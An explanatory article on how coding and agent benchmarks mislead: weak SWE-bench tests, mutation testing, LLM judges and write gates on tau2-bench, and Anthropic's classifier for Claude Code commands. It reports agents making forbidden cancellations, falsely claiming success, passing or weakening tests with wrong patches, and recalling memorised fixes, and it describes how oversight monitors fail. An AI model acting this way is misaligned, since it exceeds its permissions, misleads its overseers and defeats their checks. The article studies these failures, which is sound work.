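Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The agent gets the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests that decide the result. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after the developers' fix,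 and is meant to catch patches that break something else. The agent sees neither set, and its patch must pass every test in both.

Most audits concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks and filtered out those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. The tests still came from the developers' pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project reviews before merging. Developers write such tests to confirm one particular repair, not to distinguish every correct patch from every incorrect one.

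### Patches that passed but were wrong

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in the original repair. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the rest of each project's tests on 877 patches that SWE-bench had accepted from three agents, and 68 (7.8%) failed at least one of them. Because these tests already exist, closing this gap requires only more computing time.

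They then searched for errors that the developers' tests miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that pass with either the developers' patch or the agent's, but not both. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference is not always an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. They estimate that 11% of accepted patches are wrong, counting none of the undecided ones as wrong.

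One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, SymPy failed to create ordinary points and gave an error that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever that setting was off. This removed the error and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

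*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the test suites more aggressively by having a model write plausible but wrong patches, and then write tests that would reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that the original tests had accepted (19.8%). In one task from Django, a web framework, the patch had to convert a password to text before Django passed it to another program. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. CrowdStrike's tests had the same weakness because they used a wildcard in the last field, which never required the missing value.

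Under stronger tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The original tests accepted 394 of the agent's 500 patches, and the stronger tests accepted 311. If the stronger tests are right, the agent wrote 189 wrong patches and the original tests passed 83 of them, a false-pass rate of roughly 44%.

Yu and colleagues inspected the stronger tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required incidental details of the developers' patch. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the figures above. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches (15.2%). *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a higher figure, 26.8%, from an auditor that wrote new tests to distinguish each accepted patch from the developers' patch. That method treats any difference the tests find as evidence of an error, and the 51 undecided patches in the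 earlier study suggest that this is too strict.

Errors outside the tests also caused some false passes. *UTBoost* (2025) found 169 patches in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had wrongly recorded as passing, partly because the program that reads the test logs misread them. Fixing this program alone changed 79 results, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026).

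### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, judge patches by a wider standard than passing tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches.

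That 68% shows how much maintainers' decisions vary, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by it. After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to a failure to fix the issue, so the figure is not a count of bugs. Unlike human developers, the models had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

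### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's audit was a search for the opposite error, tests that reject correct code. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one repair to the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent that fixes the problem under any other function name fails before a single assertion runs. In another 18.8%, the tests required features that the description left out.

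OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would be flawed. METR's maintainers, by contrast, reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

A flawed task can also reveal that a model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it from Django's release notes in its reasoning. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Even a correct patch may therefore reflect memory as well as skill.

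### Where the benchmark stands

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. The successor's tests are no better at rejecting wrong code. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, slightly more than the drop on SWE-bench Verified.

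OpenAI then audited the new benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that, in separate reviews, AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks and engineers found 249. The engineers judged that 9.4% of all tasks had tests that checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

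These benchmarks can still show large differences between agents, but a score of 80% on either one is not evidence that an agent resolves 80% of issues correctly. A company's own test suite deserves at least as much suspicion, because it has probably been checked far less.

### Why running a line does not check it

Many teams judge their tests by line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Suppose the refund shop repays whatever a customer has paid and not yet got back, for up to 30 days after delivery:

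```python
def refund_due(paid, refunded, days):
    if days > 30:
        return 0
    return paid - refunded

def test_refund_due():
    assert refund_due(60, 0, 10) is not None
    assert refund_due(60, 0, 45) is not None
```

The first call runs the last line of the function and the second runs `return 0`, so coverage is 100%. But the test fails only if the function crashes or returns nothing, so it would pass a function that always returned a refund of a million dollars. Measuring coverage is useful for finding code that no test has run, but high coverage is little evidence that a test would catch a mistake.

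Language models rarely write tests with no assertions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests written by a Qwen model. Only 7.2% had no assertion, and 0.06% had one that is always true. However, counting assertions would not catch the weak test above, because it has two.

### Mutation testing, step by step

Mutation testing measures directly whether tests detect errors, by seeding faults in the code:

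1. Run the tests on the original code and confirm that they pass.
2. Make a copy of the code with one small alteration, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. This copy is a mutant.
3. Run the tests on the mutant. If any test fails, the tests have caught it. Otherwise it survives.
4. Repeat with other alterations, and divide the number caught by the number tried.

The result is the mutation score. The table shows the results of running three versions of the refund function's test against five mutants of the function. The second version checks that the first call returns exactly 60 and the second call returns exactly 0. The third version adds a customer who has already received $20 and asks for the rest on day 30: `assert refund_due(60, 20, 30) == 40`.

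| Alteration | Weak test | Exact amounts | With the third case |
|---|---|---|---|
| `days > 30` becomes `days < 30` | Survives | Caught | Caught |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Survives | Caught | Caught |
| `paid - refunded` becomes `paid + refunded` | Survives | Survives | Caught |
| `days > 30` becomes `days >= 30` | Survives | Survives | Caught |
| `days > 30` becomes `days >= 31` | Survives | Survives | Survives |
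| Mutation score | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Line coverage is 100% in all three columns. The survivors also show which test cases are missing. The plus sign survives the second version because neither call involves an earlier refund, and adding zero gives the same answer as subtracting it.

No test can catch the last mutant if `days` is always a whole number, because "more than 30" and "at least 31" then mean the same thing and the mutant is not a fault. Testers call this an equivalent mutant. Without it, the third version scores 4 out of 4. Equivalent mutants make a raw score hard to interpret, since tests that score 80% may have caught every faulty mutant or missed some, and no program can identify all the equivalent ones. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) puts their usual share at 10–15% when fixed rules generate the mutants.

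The other obstacle is computing time, which *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) lists among the main hurdles in industry. Running a ten-minute test suite against 1,000 mutants takes almost seven days of computing. A team can reduce this by mutating only the lines in the current change and running only the tests that reach them.

A test suite can have a perfect mutation score and still miss a rule that the programmer forgot, because mutants only alter existing code. If the shop's policy is not to refund gift cards, the tests could catch all four real faults while the function still refunds gift cards.

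*SWE-ABS* allows a direct comparison of coverage and mutation on real projects. The model's first batch of new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not yet run raised this to 198, and then adding tests aimed at plausible wrong patches raised it to 251.

### Mutation testing with language models at Meta

Meta uses language models to write both the mutants and the tests that catch them. In the system that Foster and colleagues describe, engineers start with a concern, such as leaks of private data. A model then creates a mutant by adding a typical bug of that kind to existing code. If the existing tests miss the bug, the model writes a test that passes on the real code and fails on the mutant. The system produced 571 new tests from 10,795 classes (units of code) in Meta's Android apps.

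Almost half of the tests, 277, added no line coverage, so a team that kept only tests that raise coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. The model also made many useless mutants, and 25% were trivially identical to the original code. In a separate step, the same model compared each mutant with the original. With a simple filter for the trivial cases, this step identified equivalent mutants with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.96.

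These tests protect code against future mistakes, but they assume its present behaviour is correct. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for bugs in a change before it merges. A model infers what the change is meant to do and lists ways it could go wrong. It turns these into mutants of the old code and writes tests to catch them. The system then runs the tests on the changed code. A failure means the change altered some behaviour, perhaps by mistake.

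This produced at least one such failure for 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% for Meta's earlier mutation-guided method. Most changes in behaviour are intended, so models and fixed rules filter the failures before anyone sees them. Becker and colleagues took 41 cases to engineers, who confirmed 8 as bugs. Four of the eight would have caused serious failures. The other 33 were mostly a small nuisance, since an engineer could dismiss an intended change within minutes. The system needs so much computing power that Meta runs it overnight, and only on changes that it rates as risky.

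### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, but an agent reads this as 30 days after the order and writes both the code and its test accordingly. The test passes, and the mutation score may be perfect. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a second agent can inherit the misreading, for instance by reading the first agent's code, explanation or tests. Even if it reads none of these, a second copy of the same model may make the same mistake because it shares the first's training data.

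In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests that models write. They had five models solve short programming tasks and kept faulty solutions that ran without crashing and failed no more than half of the reference tests. Tests the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests they wrote before any code detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference. Writing the tests first is therefore an easy improvement, though it still missed three-quarters of these faults. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on the bug and passed on the repaired version.

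*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) evaluated test suites that models wrote from a specification alone. It ran each suite on a correct human implementation and on wrong implementations by the model that wrote the suite. The last column of the table below is Youden's *J*, calculated from the other two.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct human code | Suites that passed the model's wrong code | *J* |
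|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 87.0% | −0.31 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 49.2% | −0.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 16.5% | 0.26 |

For two of the four models, a suite was more likely to pass the model's own wrong code than a person's correct code. A misreading shared by the code and the tests would produce this result, although tests that require unstated details could also explain some of the rejections of correct code. The figures for wrong code are very uncertain because they come from only 7 to 20 repositories per model. Fable 5's figure of 87.0%, for example, has a 95% interval from about 71% to 99%.

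Letting an agent revise its code until its tests pass can increase the number of wrong patches that pass. Wu and colleagues report an experiment on 449 repair tasks with model-written tests. At first, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed those tests, and 50 of them failed the hidden tests. After rounds of revision, 251 passed and 64 of them failed the hidden tests, so wrong patches made up 14 of the net gain of 22. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) calls this test overfitting, meaning that the code passes the tests the system can see but is too narrow to pass the ones it can't. An agent that can edit the tests may also weaken or delete them, so it should not be able to edit the tests that decide whether its code is merged.

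Having a separate author write the tests is not always the most important factor. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that models had repaired after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. Checks on typical inputs let through 41.0% of possible wrong repairs in their main set. One unusual input based on the update's release notes reduced this to 6.5%. Three inputs from a separate model that saw only the notes and the visible requirements reduced it to 7.0%.

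When models chose inputs to test their own repairs, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. But on the 21 tasks where Chen and colleagues could compare every pairing, tests from the repairing model did no worse than tests from other models, and the most capable model wrote the best ones. The repairing model's tests may have held up because models supplied only the inputs, while the expected answers came from running the old program on the old version of the software. A model could still overlook a case, but its misreadings couldn't affect the expected answers.

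If the shop has an older version of its refund code that it trusts, it can use that version in the same way for behaviour that shouldn't change. For new behaviour, someone who has read the policy but not the code should supply the expected amounts.

### A true test result and a false conclusion

Even a sound test by an independent author can mislead someone who concludes too much from it. Gao traces how this happened with a repair to Django. Programs often hold output in memory before sending it on, and the `flush` command sends it immediately. Django's output wrapper ignored explicit calls to `flush`, and the task was to make them work.

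A Qwen model's patch made the wrapper flush after every `write` but did not fix explicit calls to `flush`. The official test writes some text, calls `flush`, writes again, and then checks whether the underlying output was flushed at any point. The writes had flushed it, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit call, the patch failed. The patch also introduced a crash on outputs that support writing but not flushing.

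The official test failed on the original code and passed on the developers' repair, which is the standard SWE-bench uses to show that a test detects an issue. The bad patch also passed, as did a correct one from another model, Devstral. Passing showed only that a flush had occurred at some point in the sequence. Showing that explicit flushing worked would have required a test that isolated that call.

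Model-written test suites also often accept wrong code. Wu and colleagues describe a benchmark of 619 tasks that runs such suites on large pools of correct and incorrect patches. The best configuration produced tests that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix in 59.3% of tasks. Its tests accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled incorrect one in only 9.2% of tasks. This second standard is demanding, and it relies on the official tests to determine which patches are correct.

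Gao's cases are too few to show how common such errors are, and ordinary tests would have caught some of them. In another Django repair, a Qwen model's patch fixed one sorting problem and passed all six of the study's final checks, but it deleted a line that another kind of sorting needed. Django's existing tests for that kind of sorting, which were not among the six, fail on the patch.

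## Language models as judges, and gates that record an objection and carry on

A test needs a correct result defined in advance, and customer-service conversations rarely have one, so companies often have an LLM judge read the transcript and decide whether the agent handled the request well. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) measured how well these verdicts substitute for a benchmark's own scoring and tested gates meant to stop agents from making forbidden changes.

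The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. Im ran two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Each model did every task three times under each of four gate settings, which gave 2,160 episodes, or complete conversations.

### A forbidden cancellation that ended politely

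In one episode, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow the cancellation, so the agent should refuse, but it calls the cancellation tool and the database records the change. The conversation ends smoothly. The benchmark's scoring marks the episode as a failure, but an LLM judge passes it.

Im scored every episode in four ways.

| Evaluator | What it reads | What someone must supply in advance |
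|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | The final database and the agent's actions | The correct final database and required actions for each task |
| LLM judge | The customer's situation, the conversation and the tool calls | Nothing |
| LLM judge with policy | The same, plus the airline's or shop's policy | The policy |
| Write rule | A log of writes, meaning changes to the database | Whether each task calls for a write |

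The write rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, is a few lines of ordinary code. It fails an episode if the agent made a write that the task didn't call for, or made none when the task called for one, so it fails the cancellation.

The transcript given to the judge included the mistaken cancellation call. This judge did not have the policy, but the judge that had it did hardly any better.

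### A judge that agrees with itself

GPT-4.1-mini judged every episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdict matched native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Measurement theory calls getting the same result on repetition reliability. High reliability doesn't establish validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure.

The judge's consistency is also less impressive than it sounds, because the judge passed about 96% of all episodes. A program that passed 95% of them at random would give the same verdict twice on an episode about 90% of the time.

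The judge passed 929 (92.3%) of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, and it failed 17 of the 1,153 that native scoring passed. Its Youden's *J* against native scoring is 0.06, about as low as that of the lax refund check. A pass from the judge lowered the probability that an episode was a failure from 46.6% to 45.0%.

Native scoring could itself be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the benchmark's answers. They decided whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and been right to make or withhold a write. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes, native scoring agreed with their labels for request handling in 81.8% of cases and the judge agreed in 58.4%. Passing every episode would have given 56.8% agreement.

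The labels confirmed 11 forbidden writes. The judge and the judge with the policy both passed all 11. Im had shortened long transcripts to save space, which might have removed the evidence, so the two judges read the 120 episodes again in full. The judge then passed 10 of the 11, and the judge with the policy still passed all 11.

A company can't safely rely on somebody else's validation of a judge either. *Reliability without Validity* compared 21 judge models on three benchmarks, and some models' rankings changed by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another.

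### What sways a judge, and what it never gets to read

Confident language seems to be one reason judge models miss failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs in which the agent told the customer it had done something but the database showed it hadn't. Five judge models tried to separate these runs from real successes on tau2-bench. The best AUROC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, and giving judges the full task specification didn't raise it. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated conversations with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than conversations that admitted failure. Deleting the agent's closing message before the judge read the rest gave the best result. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may be harder to sway.

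A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged 10% of runs for review, compared with 13% for the best judge. But the classifier had learned the vocabulary of particular agents and tasks. Its AUROC was about 0.83 on new tasks of the same kinds, but fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

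A judge may also never receive the evidence it needs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk and planted one error at a time in correct runs. In one kind of error, the agent pays the right amount without first checking whether the customer is eligible, and its reply to the customer doesn't change. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of errors in each of four categories that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the error-free versions of the same runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

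When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these errors and none of 100 clean runs. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged 99% of faulty runs, but also 100% of clean ones. The two models would look almost equally good if only the share of errors caught were reported.

Instructions to check each step take little effort to add and are worth trying, but they may help less elsewhere. All of Mohammadi's correct runs follow the same six-step script, so a missing step is easy to notice. Advani's judges also received step-by-step instructions in one condition, and none scored above 0.59.

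### A stronger judge, with and without the policy

Im also gave the 120 labelled episodes to GPT-4.1 and to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model. Every judge in the table had the full transcript. The last column gives *J* for judging whether the agent handled the request correctly, calculated from the study's weighted error rates.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 | *J* |
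|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 0.26 |
| Write rule | 0 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 | 0.64 |

Sol was a far better judge than the other two models, but without the policy it still passed more than half of the forbidden writes. Giving it the policy made it stricter but worse at telling good episodes from bad. It then caught every forbidden write, but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered entirely correct.

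Sol may have failed some of those 40 episodes for missteps that the agent later corrected. The annotators had decided to call such episodes compliant if the final state followed the policy. They found compliance hard to judge and agreed on only 74.2% of episodes, even after a meeting to align their criteria. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched the compliance labels at least as well as any of the four main evaluators did.

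### What the write rule needs and what it misses

The definition of a forbidden write guarantees the write rule's perfect score on them. Im counted a write as forbidden only if the annotators judged the decision wrong and the benchmark called for no write, and the rule marks as failed every episode that meets the second condition. Its *J* of 0.47 is better evidence, because the annotators judged the handling of the request without the benchmark's answers. On that measure, the rule, which uses no model, did about as well as Sol, though with only 120 episodes, either could be moderately better.

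The annotators found 53 wrong decisions about changing the database, and the rule missed 29 of them. It caught the 11 forbidden writes and 13 cases where the agent failed to make a required write. In 25 of the cases it missed, the agent made a required write but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. In the refund shop, for example, the rule would pass a $600 refund when the shop owed $60.

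A check on database changes can also reward an agent for doing nothing. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 tau2-bench airline tasks in which the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so the check can't distinguish an agent that properly refused a request from one that ignored the customer.

The rule also depends on labels that somebody has to set beforehand. The benchmark has one for each task. Im suggests that a company could instead label each type of request by whether a write should follow. The shop might label "refund, more than 30 days after delivery" as calling for no write. Ordinary code, not the agent, would then have to look up the delivery date and assign the request to a type.

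### Three gate settings, one of which blocks

Evaluators like these judge an episode after it ends, when the reservation is already gone. Im's gates checked each write before the agent made it. GPT-4.1-mini used the policy and a summary of the conversation to judge whether the proposed write was justified. The three settings differed in what happened when a write failed this check.

1. The software recorded the failure, and the write went ahead unchanged.
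2. The agent received the objection and could redraft the write up to twice. If the last draft still failed, it went ahead.
3. The agent could redraft as before, but if the last draft failed, the software blocked the write and ended the episode.

The first setting is an advisory gate, so it can't reduce forbidden writes. The second might lead an agent to reconsider, but the gate fails open at its retry limit, so an agent that repeats its attempt three times can proceed. In the design by Afoud and Wu, a component that uses up its retries must decline the task and name the check that rejected it.

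Without gates, agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%). All but two were in the airline tasks, where the policy often requires a refusal. Im compared each episode with the matching one under the third setting. In 21 pairs a forbidden write occurred only without gates, and in 15 it occurred only with them, so the total fell from 60 to 54. The reduction was not statistically significant for either model in either domain.

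The blocking gate stopped only 15 episodes. Its verifier was the same small model that had passed all 11 forbidden writes when it served as a judge with the policy, so it probably approved most of them here too. In half of the episodes the agent also ran on this model, and similar models can share errors.

### An evidence summary that left out the evidence

The gates also stopped legitimate work. Seventeen retail episodes with GPT-4.1 ended with the right decision about a write when there were no gates but the wrong one under the third setting, and only 4 changed from wrong to right. The difference isn't significant after correction for the number of tests, so it could be chance, but Im traced two of the failures to a specific fault.

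To keep the verifier's input short, the software gave it only the first 800 characters of each of the 20 most recent messages. If these excerpts totaled more than 6,000 characters, the software kept only the last eight.

In one episode, a customer asked for a permitted change to an order that was still pending. The word "pending" came at about character 950 of the order record, so the verifier never received it. It rejected the change five times, mostly because it saw nothing in the conversation that confirmed the order's status, and the software blocked the write. In the other episode, the customer proved their identity early on. Several long order records then pushed the summary over its limit, and the software dropped the messages containing the proof. The verifier objected three times, twice saying the customer wasn't authenticated, and the agent gave up. The LLM judge passed both episodes.

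In retail, 59.4% of records exceeded the 800-character limit, compared with 27.5% of airline records. The fault may therefore explain why the gates seemed to do most harm in retail, but Im didn't repair the summary and rerun the episodes. An audit caught a similar fault in the material prepared for the human annotators before they started.

An advisory gate would have been a safe way to find this problem, because a mistaken objection goes into a log and the customer still gets the change. Someone who read a few dozen logged objections would probably have noticed that the verifier kept asking for facts that were in the records. Running a new gate in advisory mode for a few weeks is sensible if a person reviews the objections and then switches on blocking.

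### Successful episodes with broken rules

Native scoring did best in Im's comparison, but it mostly measures the end result. An agent can reach the correct final database after telling the customer something false or skipping a required check. Cao, Driouich and Thomas call this corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026). They examined runs by three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and found at least one violation in 27–78% of the successful runs, depending on the model and domain. Typical violations were misstated policies and invented flight details.

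They found these violations with an LLM judge. GPT-5 received the policy, the task's correct answer and the whole transcript, then answered separate questions, such as whether the agent's statements about the policy were accurate. They checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged by hand and confirmed 93.8–95.2%, depending on the model. They didn't report a similar check of the successes that the judge had cleared, so its false-pass rate is unknown. The result still suggests that a judge with specific questions and the right documents can be useful.

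*PolicyGuide* (2026) looked for one kind of policy violation, a write made without first doing a required look-up. In otherwise successful tau2-bench runs, 25.4% of an ordinary agent's airline writes and 47.6% of its retail writes had this fault. With a guard that inspected one action at a time, the airline rate rose to 32.5% and the retail rate barely changed, at 47.3%. A system that guided the agent through the whole procedure reduced the rates to 15.6% and 34.7%.

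Judges often miss skipped steps even when they have the full record. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) took 200 correct records of procedures and made six faulty versions of each, for example by removing a step or swapping two. The best judge that read the records, GPT-5.4, missed 29.0% of the 1,200 faults. It did no better when given a structured description of the required steps and their order, and passed 185 of the 200 records with swapped steps.

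A program that matched each record against the required steps caught every fault and raised no false alarms. This was a best case, because the program worked from audited descriptions of both what should have happened and what did. When GPT-5.4 extracted what had happened from the text, the program still detected faults with 98.2% accuracy. Using the model to read messy text and code to do the comparison seems sound. People still have to write out and audit the required steps, which averaged 11 per procedure in the study.

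*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives an example in which the judges had no record at all. An agent had to find out whether someone had created a certain page in Confluence, a simulated company's document store. It answered that the page didn't exist. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it. One judge, Kimi-K2.6, scored the answer 0.9 out of 1 and credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date". Another, ChatGPT-5.5, gave it 0.85. A program with the answer key gave it 0, and the log of the agent's searches showed why the answer was wrong. This is only one example, and few real companies have a complete record of what the agent should have found.

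### Rules first, then judges

Afoud and Wu's pilot sensibly runs rules in ordinary code first, so a judge reads only the work that passes them. The rules rejected work 24 times, and 8 of these rejections led to a different answer that then passed. The judges that checked answers rejected work 3 times, once with the same result. These numbers are tiny, and the judge was the same small model that had done the work. But the rules cost nothing to run, so there is little reason to pay for a model to find an empty answer or a missing field.

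A judge can also show developers which rules they lack. The only correction a judge made came when the agent submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. The placeholder had passed all seven rules for answers, and Afoud and Wu then needed only three lines of code to catch it. They recommend running a judge during development, writing rules for the errors it catches repeatedly, and keeping it in the live system only for what rules can't express.

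Quite a lot falls into that last group. A database query can't show that an agent misunderstood a complaint, was rude, or cited a document that doesn't support its claim. In exploratory runs with larger models, Afoud and Wu's answer judge rejected fluent answers that had passed every rule, for instance because the evidence concerned a different person. Suppose the refund agent pays the right amount and then promises a free replacement that the shop doesn't offer. The database would be correct, so the false promise can only be caught by reading the message.

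A judge may not catch invented promises, though. Mohammadi planted them in 50 replies. The rules caught none, and the judge that had found every skipped eligibility check caught 18%. Almost all of its catches involved the same one of the four promises used in the test. Developers worried about invented promises would need to test their judge on them specifically.

Judges do better when success is easy to observe. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges read records, including screenshots, of agents operating phone apps. A judge chosen for its results on other benchmarks was right 85.7–92.1% of the time on five new ones. Its typical errors include marking a successful run as failed because the change, such as a deleted database entry, doesn't show on the screen.

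Im's counts suggest that a good judge and a simple rule would complement each other. Sol without the policy caught 34 of the 53 wrong decisions about writes, and 5 of those 34 were forbidden writes. The write rule caught at most 13 of the other 29, so Sol caught at least 16 errors that the rule missed. Failing an episode whenever either one flagged it would have caught at least 40 of the 53, as many as native scoring did, and would have failed at most 13 of the 55 fully correct episodes. Im didn't test this combination, which would still need a label for each request but not a complete answer key.

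## Human approval of agents' commands

When neither a rule nor a judge can settle whether an action is right, many pipelines ask a person. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, people caught fewer than one in seven plainly dangerous commands, even though a person can understand the situation and has a stake in the result.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. In manual mode, it shows the developer any command that needs permission and waits for an answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, where people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

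In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions. It is a language model that takes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls as input and either allows or blocks the next action. Its input excludes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

### One dangerous prompt in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two kinds of check. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

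The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

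Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. The drop is still what fatigue would produce, but fatigue can't be the only reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early in a session.

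### What the experiment leaves open

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer whose own database is at risk might read the commands more carefully. But people who know that someone is evaluating them often take more care, so the results could be biased in either direction.

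Anthropic gives no wrongful-block rate for this experiment, but rates from elsewhere allow a rough estimate of Youden's *J*. In an earlier test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, its *J* here would be 0.89. Ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts, and if the testers refused safe commands at the same rate, their *J* would be 0.11. The classifier would have to block almost 80% of safe commands for its *J* to fall that low, so its lead over these testers looks secure, though the size of the lead is uncertain.

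Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found harm at the level of deleting production data in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the kind of work they were doing, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

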